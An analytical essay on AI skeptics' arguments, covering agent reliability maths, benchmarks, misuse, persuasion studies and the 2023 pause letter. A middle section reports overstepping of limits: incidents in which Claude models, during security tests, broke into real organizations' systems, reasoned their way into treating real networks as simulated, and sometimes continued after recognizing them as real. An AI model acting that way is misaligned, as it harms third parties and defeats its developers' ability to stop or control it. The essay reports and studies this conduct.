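Agents also have more chances to go wrong on long tasks. Suppose a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

The same mathematics also gives grounds for optimism. If *p* is the accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a seemingly trivial gain in per-step accuracy can make far longer tasks possible. Whether this reduces failures depends on how people use the improvement. If they respond to a tenfold drop in the error rate by giving the system tasks ten times as long, each task fails about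 as often as before, and more may depend on it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025 it found that the length of tasks that the best agents could complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained these results fairly well. On this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

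In Ord's model, the task length an AI can manage with 99% success is about one-seventieth of the length it can manage with 50% success. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If Ord's model held, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about ten minutes with 99% success, or just under an hour at the top of METR's range.

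These figures also show progress that a skeptic shouldn't dismiss. In January Cotra guessed that the best 50% length would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March that guess already seemed much too low. In November METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Ord calculated that, with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% length would reach any given value about four years after the 50% length did. With a four-month doubling time, the lag would be about two years.

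Benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark of how long a task AI can handle with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times the task length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. A company that relied on the benchmark to decide how much work to give its agents could badly overestimate what they can do.

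The 63% figure is a calculation that assumes independent, uncorrected errors, not a measurement of a real agent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, and Ord suggests that people may do better on long tasks partly for this reason. Errors also cluster, since one wrong assumption can spoil everything that follows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful starting model but not a confirmed law, and describes runs that either go fine or go catastrophically off course. For the same average number of errors, clustering means that fewer tasks contain any error, but those that do may fail more severely.

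Most steps an agent takes can't do much damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, only two of which had any outside effect. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An average error rate over all 98 actions would hide the importance of those two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the related point that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

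### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed severe failures in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September it described a fourth incident and revised its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off-limits, and the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

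The models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic initially concluded that they had believed it. On closer study, Anthropic found that this reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Making it clearer to the model that the environment was real also did not meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

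The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped once it realized the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued.

The incidents showed both unreliability and high capability. The models misjudged their situation, but they also worked for between about 10 and 34 hours per run and broke into systems that real organizations were using. A much weaker model could have made the same mistake without harming anyone, because it would have failed to get in.

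The unreliability also differs somewhat from the kind Marcus described in 2023, because an inadequate model of the world doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5 discounted evidence that its copies could interpret correctly. Anthropic called the behavior biased reasoning and recklessness, and classed it as misalignment, meaning that the model acted against what its developers intended. The incidents therefore support the argument's conclusion better than its first premise, since operators could not count on the system to stop, regardless of what it understood.

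They also resemble the problem Parnas described, because the failure came in a combination of conditions that nobody had tried. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

It was also rare, at least by one count. The first search covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents it found involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The models might not have had internet access in all of these runs, so the rate among runs where they did could be far higher. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four. But misconfiguration cannot explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate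 test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions.

Newer models did better. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic was assessing its own products and is cautious about whether these results carry over to the real world, but it has also given METR access for an independent investigation. The improvement is large, but it would be canceled out if such situations became three times as common.

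### What would weaken the argument

Expected harm over a year can be written as

N × e × u × L

where N is the number of uses, e the error rate, u the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and L the average loss from an uncaught error. Giving AI more power mainly raises u and L, because people check less of its work and each action can do more. If use triples in a year while u and L both double, the error rate has to fall to a twelfth of its former level just to keep harm constant.

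The argument weakens if reliability rises faster than use and delegated power together, which could happen even while AI spreads quickly. Developers might make agents much better at recognizing when they are likely to fail and handing the task back in time. People might also keep checking the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer approves the output before it takes effect. An unattended customer-service agent with the same error rate would pass its mistakes directly to customers.

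The measurements from 2025 and 2026 are much more informative about e than about the other three quantities. They show real improvement on some kinds of error and very little on others. To find out whether harm is growing, researchers would also need to know how much unsupervised work companies give to AI and how much damage the failures do. On their own, neither the chatbot mistakes that skeptics cite nor the benchmark gains that developers cite are enough to show whether harm is growing or shrinking.

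Marcus's comparison with aviation suggests a way to decide when the objection no longer applies. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They suggest organizations could similarly require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an AI agent from a trial into real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. If an agent met a well-chosen threshold for a job, unreliability would no longer be a reason to keep it out of that job, even if people still disagreed about whether it understood anything.

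## The argument from misuse and misplaced trust

An unreliable system does harm by mistake, but a system can also do harm while working as intended, because people use it to hurt others or trust it more than they should. Skeptics have cited both misuse and misplaced trust in arguing for restrictions.

A system only needs to produce fluent text cheaply to be misused. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), the interviewer suggested that Marcus worried more about malicious people using AI than about machines becoming malicious. Marcus said this was "100% true".

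The argument from misplaced trust is that people see a machine use language and credit it with a mind it lacks. They may then grow attached to it, or let it make decisions it shouldn't make. This argument depends much more than the argument from misuse on skeptics being right that the machine doesn't understand. A phishing email does the same damage whether or not the machine that wrote it understands it, but a lonely person's trust in a chatbot would seem less misplaced if the chatbot understood them.

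### ELIZA and the tasks that demand wisdom

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. It found the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence, matched the sentence to a pattern, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a template. It could answer "I am worried about my exam" with "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on."

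ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's approach, in which the therapist often reflects a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion.

Weizenbaum was unprepared for how people reacted to his program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought programs like this could treat patients, and Kenneth Colby and his colleagues imagined one computer handling several hundred of them an hour. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

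His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, denied that a computer could understand people as people understand each other. He thought this understanding comes from having a body, growing up among other people and needing them, so any intelligence a computer acquired would be alien to human concerns. He argued that judges and therapists need more than correct rules, and that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom."

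The word "now" makes this objection sound temporary, but Weizenbaum also had a permanent one. He thought it wrong to put a computer in a role that requires respect, understanding and love between people, even if it could do the job. His third worry was technologies with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap for governments to listen in on telephone calls. This argument from misuse gets stronger as the technology improves.

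John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the book in a review that year. He thought a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce one that did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in 2019 that Weizenbaum could never decide whether AI was impossible, or possible but evil.

The complaint has some force. If computers can never be wise, it follows easily that we shouldn't give them tasks that need wisdom, but if they can be, Weizenbaum has to rely on the claim that some relationships ought to be between people. That claim is harder to prove, though no benchmark can refute it. A patient might reasonably want to be understood by somebody, and a program that wasn't somebody wouldn't provide that, even if it had a better cure rate.

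### Dennett's case against counterfeit people

Dennett had argued for decades that a machine could in principle have a mind, but he thought the chatbots of 2023 were impostors. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023), he accused companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism".

Dennett had long studied what he called the intentional stance, the habit of predicting how something will behave by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The habit works well on people and animals. He thought people could hardly help extending it to anything that seems to talk sensibly, which gives whoever controls such a machine influence over them.

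Dennett compared these fakes to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the person who accepts it, but many forgeries also make people distrust genuine notes. If fake people become common online, real people can no longer show that they are real. Dennett thought this put democracy at risk, since it depends on citizens who can find out what is true. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*.

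He proposed making it illegal to create counterfeit people or pass them on, as it already is with counterfeit money. AI companies would build in a hard-to-remove watermark, modeled on the pattern that lets copiers recognize banknotes, and phone and computer makers would install software to detect it and warn the user. He also wanted severe penalties and, according to Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?*, would have been reassured to know that executives and their technicians risked life in prison as well as billions in restitution.

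Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's alarm came partly from an experiment with his own writings. Anna Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague had fine-tuned GPT-3, already an old model by 2023, on his work and asked it philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett then tried to pick his real answer from a set of five, and succeeded about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

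Dennett signed the extinction statement two weeks after his essay came out, but he counts as a skeptic who supported a risk measure because of the essay.

His measures fit his reasons better than a limit on training would have. They would leave companies free to build stronger models as long as nobody passed them off as human. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist, and the penalties are extreme. A more practical problem is that a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer can leave out the watermark. Labels also wouldn't help someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew she was typing to a program.

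Deception of the kind Dennett described has already happened on a small scale. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, used invented identities and tailored their arguments to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and Reddit then banned the accounts.

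### Scoring Marcus's forecast

In the Marketplace interview, Marcus said that "we're about to enter an information apocalypse". His most immediate concern was the 2024 US election, which he expected to be a "train wreck". He said it would be easy to produce fake news stories that seemed to come from real publications, with many variations of each, and that nobody would be able to tell the difference. He feared that people would end up believing nothing.

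He didn't say what would count as a train wreck, so the forecast is hard to score exactly. But 2024 did not look much like one. There were some serious incidents, including a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January primary. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. In 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations that used its models. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

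Fakes that nobody detected wouldn't appear in these figures. Even so, a flood large enough to wreck an election should have left more traces.

AI came into campaigning two years later, mostly through advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. For the November 2026 midterms, its staff looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and checked ads for telltale visuals, and by May they had found 33 ads with about $20 million behind them. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the count at 164 ads and just under $80 million by September 4. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million by October 11. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated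 ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total for the election at $187 million, with about 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

These are undercounts, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and the people coding the ads can miss it. They also combine very different uses of AI. In some ads, AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. More than 70% of the videos found by October had no AI disclosure.

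Spending a lot on ads doesn't mean they worked. Tadepalli points out that Republicans lost badly and that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One would expect the opposite if Republican AI ads had won over many voters late in the campaign. This is weak evidence, since the party might have done worse without the ads, but it doesn't suggest an apocalypse.

Some campaigns also let chatbots exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat whose campaign did this, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI". Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

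Marcus was right that convincing fakes would become cheap and that politicians would use them. He was wrong about 2024, and so far he seems to have greatly overestimated the damage. His prediction that people would stop believing anything is harder to judge. In a March 2026 Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, but that doesn't show how many had given up on finding the truth.

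Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that AI video had been good enough for a couple of years but campaigns are slow to take up new technology. If he is right, slow adoption delayed the fakes more than the technology's limits did, and a pause on training new models in 2023 would have done little about them. Rules on campaign ads address the problem more directly. At least 29 states have laws that prohibit or restrict AI in such ads, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that FiftyPlusOne cites.

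### What the persuasion experiments found

Ads and text messages are crude compared with a long conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people who are willing to have one, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

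The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
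|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Debaters still trailed the AI after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against it and see what it would have said in their place. They wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

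In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

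In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive, with Claude the strongest and Grok the weakest. But a campaign can't pay millions of voters for their attention, as researchers pay survey participants.

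Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

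The two experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. AI persuades people well when they listen to its argument, but they usually don't listen. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and each reply leads to a conversation as effective as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The average shift across all 1,000 voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points, and about 0.03 points once the effect has faded to 1.9. This rough calculation mixes British policy views with American campaigning, and it favors the AI because many people who reply don't stay for a full conversation.

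The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this trouble getting attention. If a 1-percentage-point shift held across 100 million users, a million people would change sides on the policy. That would make whoever controls the model a bigger worry than a campaign or a spammer who uses it. But Velez and colleagues tested only one policy, and the company would find it hard to keep an effort on that scale secret.

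### How much ability misuse needs

Bulk fraud fits the skeptics' premise best. A scam is profitable if the average gain per message exceeds the cost per message. Suppose each success brings in $500. If a person needs three minutes to write a personal message and their time is worth $10 an hour, each message costs 50 cents and the scam must fool one recipient in 1,000 to break even. If a model writes the message for a tenth of a cent, one in 500,000 is enough. The scam can therefore be profitable even if the writing is mediocre and the model understands almost nothing.

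But scammers also have to deal with the people who answer. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that implausible stories about Nigerian fortunes help the scammer, because everyone except the most gullible drops out before taking up any of his time. With a chatbot that can carry on the correspondence, a scammer no longer needs that filter and can pursue people who need more persuading. Carrying on a correspondence takes more ability than sending spam, since the chatbot has to stay plausible over many messages.

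Out-persuading a debating champion is much harder. A skeptic who thought LLMs were fluent but shallow should have expected the champions to win. The AI's advantage came from volume, which gives such a skeptic a partial reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the AI's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and that participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. This is close to what Marcus feared, a machine that wins people over with a flood of plausible material. But the slowed-down AI still matched elite debaters who had many hours of preparation, so volume doesn't fully explain its performance.

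AI argues just as readily for something false, at least when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Such safeguards can work where the developer controls the model, but a propagandist running his own copy would leave the instruction out.

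Hacking also ranges from sending out known malicious code, which takes little skill, to finding flaws that nobody has noticed, which takes a lot. The Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems during security tests worked for many hours and dealt with obstacles. Marcus wrote in 2023 that GPTs regurgitate ideas rather than invent them. A system that can only regurgitate should be poor at finding new flaws.

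Some of this evidence therefore weakens the case for skepticism about AI capabilities. A skeptic can cite spam and cloned voices and still believe that AI is not very capable, but one who cites the persuasion experiments or autonomous break-ins has to accept that it does some difficult things very well, and should have more doubt about their other claims about its performance. They can still argue that LLMs don't understand anything, but that is then a much weaker guide to how dangerous LLMs are.

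### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many people who worry about fraud and propaganda think warnings about extinction draw attention away from those problems. If they are right, a skeptic who joined a campaign that used such warnings would undermine their own cause.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines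 they read.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk makes the public worry less about others, but it doesn't show the same for institutions. Legislatures have limited days for hearings and newspapers have limited pages, so attention to extinction may leave less time or space for fraud even if voters care about both. To test that, researchers would have to track what lawmakers and editors did after the warnings of 2023, rather than how people respond to headlines in an experiment.

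## Why people signed a letter they only partly believed

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the pause letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, signed it although he thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Both explained their decisions to Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who set out in spring 2023 to learn what the less famous signatories believed. The press had mostly focused on a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

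### What the early signatories said

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 people and made a questionnaire for signatories who had no time to talk.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or not the right step. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one respondent put it. Another hadn't read the whole letter. But every signatory the students heard from thought companies were developing AI too fast.

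Six months after the letter came out, its organizer, Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he, too, had not expected it to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4.

The study shows that people like Vardi existed, but it is weak evidence of how common they were. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a course and acknowledged that their sample was tiny and biased. Only 26% of their emails led to a contribution, and people with complicated views may have been more willing to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. They don't give a number for their "large majority". If it was 30 of the 37 contributors, and everyone else they contacted believed in the apocalyptic scenario, then only 21% of the 143 people contacted didn't believe in it. They also contacted only signatories, so they couldn't compare them with colleagues who had refused to sign.

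Hindsight may have affected the answers too. Most of the conversations were in late April and early May 2023, when the letter had attracted a lot of attention and the labs had not paused. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March might have preferred to say later that they had only wanted the letter to get attention.

At least one signatory voiced reservations within days of the letter's release. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, 2023) that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He had signed because GPT-4 arrived before people had learned much about how ChatGPT could be used and misused.

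On the students' questionnaire, people answered on a scale from 1 to 5 whether AGI was likely within a lifetime and whether a moratorium was necessary. The appendix charts each question separately, so readers can't tell whether the people who doubted AGI were the ones who wanted a moratorium. The charts may also cover only about 16 people, if the interviewees didn't fill in the questionnaire. And the question about AGI would miss skeptics like LeCun, who expects AGI to come from something other than LLMs.

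### What they hoped to achieve

Many signatories didn't blame the developers. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year at OpenAI, attributed the speed of AI development to competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies had no wish to destroy the world but did not trust one another to slow down. A lab might want everyone to slow down but keep going itself, because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A public letter could help a little by giving a cautious manager something to cite when arguing for restraint.

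Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter did give companies this kind of cover. He believed they had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise. The Decoder, an AI news site, later wrote that the letter had not affected the industry's pace. Even full compliance might have been hard to notice at first. OpenAI told Wired it was not training GPT-5 at the time, so it could have observed the pause for a while without changing its plans.

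Alessandro Perilli, the head of a British research firm, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. But he thought a letter was the only way to get so much attention from journalists and regulators.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, also had regulators in mind, saying that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. He called the industry's approach "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway business that moved fast and broke things. In his view, regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, similarly said that a civil engineer who invents a new way to build bridges doesn't just build one and let the public try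 it.

These arguments are about release, so they support rules on deployment better than they support a limit on training. Barto said that regulation should not inhibit research. A large training run can be both research and product development, so it is unclear how much of the letter's main demand would remain if research were exempt.

Other signatories mainly wanted to reach the public. Baeza-Yates knew the famous names could give the letter impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His own worries included phishing, political division and the automation of white-collar work. He said doomsday was not upon us and took no position on whether it was coming.

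Joe Kwon, who researched how to make models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction. He thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. He saw the letter as an attempt to find some common ground among as many people as possible.

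Support for the letter partly fits what Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized" agreement, in which people back the same result for different reasons. But this agreement was looser, because Koppel and Baeza-Yates disagreed about both the reasons and whether the pause was the right thing to ask for.

### Capability skeptics among the signatories

Someone can reject the apocalyptic scenario without doubting what AI can do. According to Struckman and Kupiec, Winfield thought AI systems were remarkably capable, though terribly inefficient. Barto warned that a system will optimize the objective people give it, which may be the wrong one. This is more worrying the more capable the system is. Vardi and Baeza-Yates doubted the letter, but Struckman and Kupiec report nothing to show that they doubted LLMs could reason or lead to AGI. None of the four is clearly a capability skeptic.

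Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, came closer. He told the students that AI was "not anywhere near human cognition" but that for many jobs it only had to be good enough. As someone who writes and does math, he felt vaguely threatened. But his doubt was about the systems of 2023, and he did not predict where they would lead.

A columnist for Big Think signed the letter and explained why a week later, writing that LLMs "don't know anything" and that no killer AI was coming soon because there is no one "in there". But the columnist thought the tools were powerful and available to anyone, and that companies were rushing them out for profit. One chatbot had disclosed people's names, addresses and bank account numbers, and a medical chatbot had answered yes when doctors asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves.

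The column's examples are better than its theory. An LLM computes its response from numbers it learned in training and doesn't need to look anything up, so the column is wrong to describe it as searching a sprawling database. A system can also be dangerous without someone "in there", as the Claude break-ins of 2026 showed.

The columnist also suggested that a pause could apply only to the public release of unpredictable tools and let research continue. That would have addressed the harms the column described better than the pause in training that the letter called for.

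In June 2023 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a scorecard of 22 well-known experts, listing their views on whether LLMs would lead to AGI, their views on catastrophe, and the statements they had signed. The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI* reported that eight of them thought LLMs could lead to AGI and four thought AGI could lead to doomsday. Confidence in the technology therefore did not always come with fear of it, since at least four of the eight were not counted as thinking AGI could lead to doomsday. Neither were at least ten of the other 14.

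These totals don't show how many of the 14 signed the pause letter, or how many were firm skeptics rather than undecided. The magazine's editors assigned the answers, so even a full count would depend on their judgment. An expert who thinks LLMs will be one part of an AGI could reasonably go under either "yes" or "no". With only 22 people, moving two or three could change the result a good deal. The editors also chose experts who were already prominent in the debate, so the scorecard can't show how common any combination of views was among AI researchers.

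### What a signature is evidence of

Someone who signs an open letter may endorse the whole text, only its main demand, or only the effects of publishing it. The list of signatories did not show which of these each person meant. Stone had reservations about the text but wanted developers to slow down. Baeza-Yates rejected both the letter's request and the reasons it gave, which left publicity as his only reason to sign.

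The pause letter presented its most alarming ideas as questions, which made signatures harder to interpret. One question was whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. Someone who thinks LLMs will never be minds can sincerely answer "no", and so can someone who expects such minds next year.

A signature is still evidence of what a person believes. Suppose an institute asks 1,000 experts to sign a letter, and 200 of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If 60% of those 200 sign, and 20% of the other 800, the letter gets 120 signatures from people who expect a catastrophe and 160 from people who don't. An observer who sees someone's name on the list should raise the estimated chance that this person expects a catastrophe from 20% to 43%. But 57% of the signatories don't expect one, so it would be a mistake to describe the list as 280 experts warning of catastrophe.

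It is safer to infer that people who signed the pause letter early thought AI development was moving too fast, since everyone in the students' study agreed on that. Many readers inferred more. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some researchers in AI ethics called signatories "X-riskers" or "doomers". The paper itself calls both the pause letter and the extinction statement "the Pause letters", although the statement did not ask for a pause.

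Organizers can make signatures easier to interpret by asking people to endorse fewer claims. Columbia Journalism Review explained that the extinction statement had only 22 words because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. A signature on that statement is therefore fairly good evidence that someone takes the risk of extinction seriously.

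The Center for AI Safety later described its own statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame. That description of the letter fits its text but poorly explains why most of the people in the students' study signed it.

Part of the explanation is that deciding to sign a letter is different from deciding whether its main demand is a good idea. The rule p × r × H + D > C compares the benefits of a measure with its cost, assuming that the measure goes ahead. A potential signatory also has to ask what one more name will do. Signing makes sense if

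q × V + A > K

where

- q is how much the signature raises the chance of a pause;
- V is the net value of the pause, which is negative if the pause would do more harm than good;
- A is the value of the attention that the signature adds;
- K is the cost to the signatory of being misunderstood.

Suppose someone thinks a pause would be a bad mistake and sets V at −50. If their signature raises the chance of a pause by only one percentage point, qV is −0.5. With A at 3 and K at 1, the left side is 2.5. Signing then makes sense even though the person opposes the pause, because V has little effect on the decision when q is close to zero.

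This reasoning gets risky when many people use it. If hundreds of experts sign because they are sure no pause will follow, regulators see hundreds of experts asking for one, and a pause becomes more likely. The signatories could then help bring about a measure that few of them wanted.

### The objection to signing with reservations

People can sincerely ask for something they don't expect to get, as when a union asks for a 10% raise but expects 4%. Similarly, many of the students' interviewees liked the idea of a pause but didn't think it would happen.

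Signing a letter that asks for something you don't want is harder to defend. Perilli told the students that he didn't "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinize the data and methods used in training. A legislator who saw his name under a call to stop training the largest models would have wrongly concluded that he wanted the training to stop, and nothing in the letter indicated his actual view.

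Signing could also damage a person's credibility. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who supported the letter, its critic Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause so early would make people less likely to heed later warnings.

A signatory's credibility could suffer even if the letter succeeded. Suppose the labs had paused for six months and written protocols that they said made their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", as the letter demanded. A signatory who had never believed such protocols were possible would then have had to object, and the labs could fairly have asked why that person had signed. The signatory could reply that the letter called for *at least* six months, but the letter had presented the protocols as something labs and outside experts could write during the pause.

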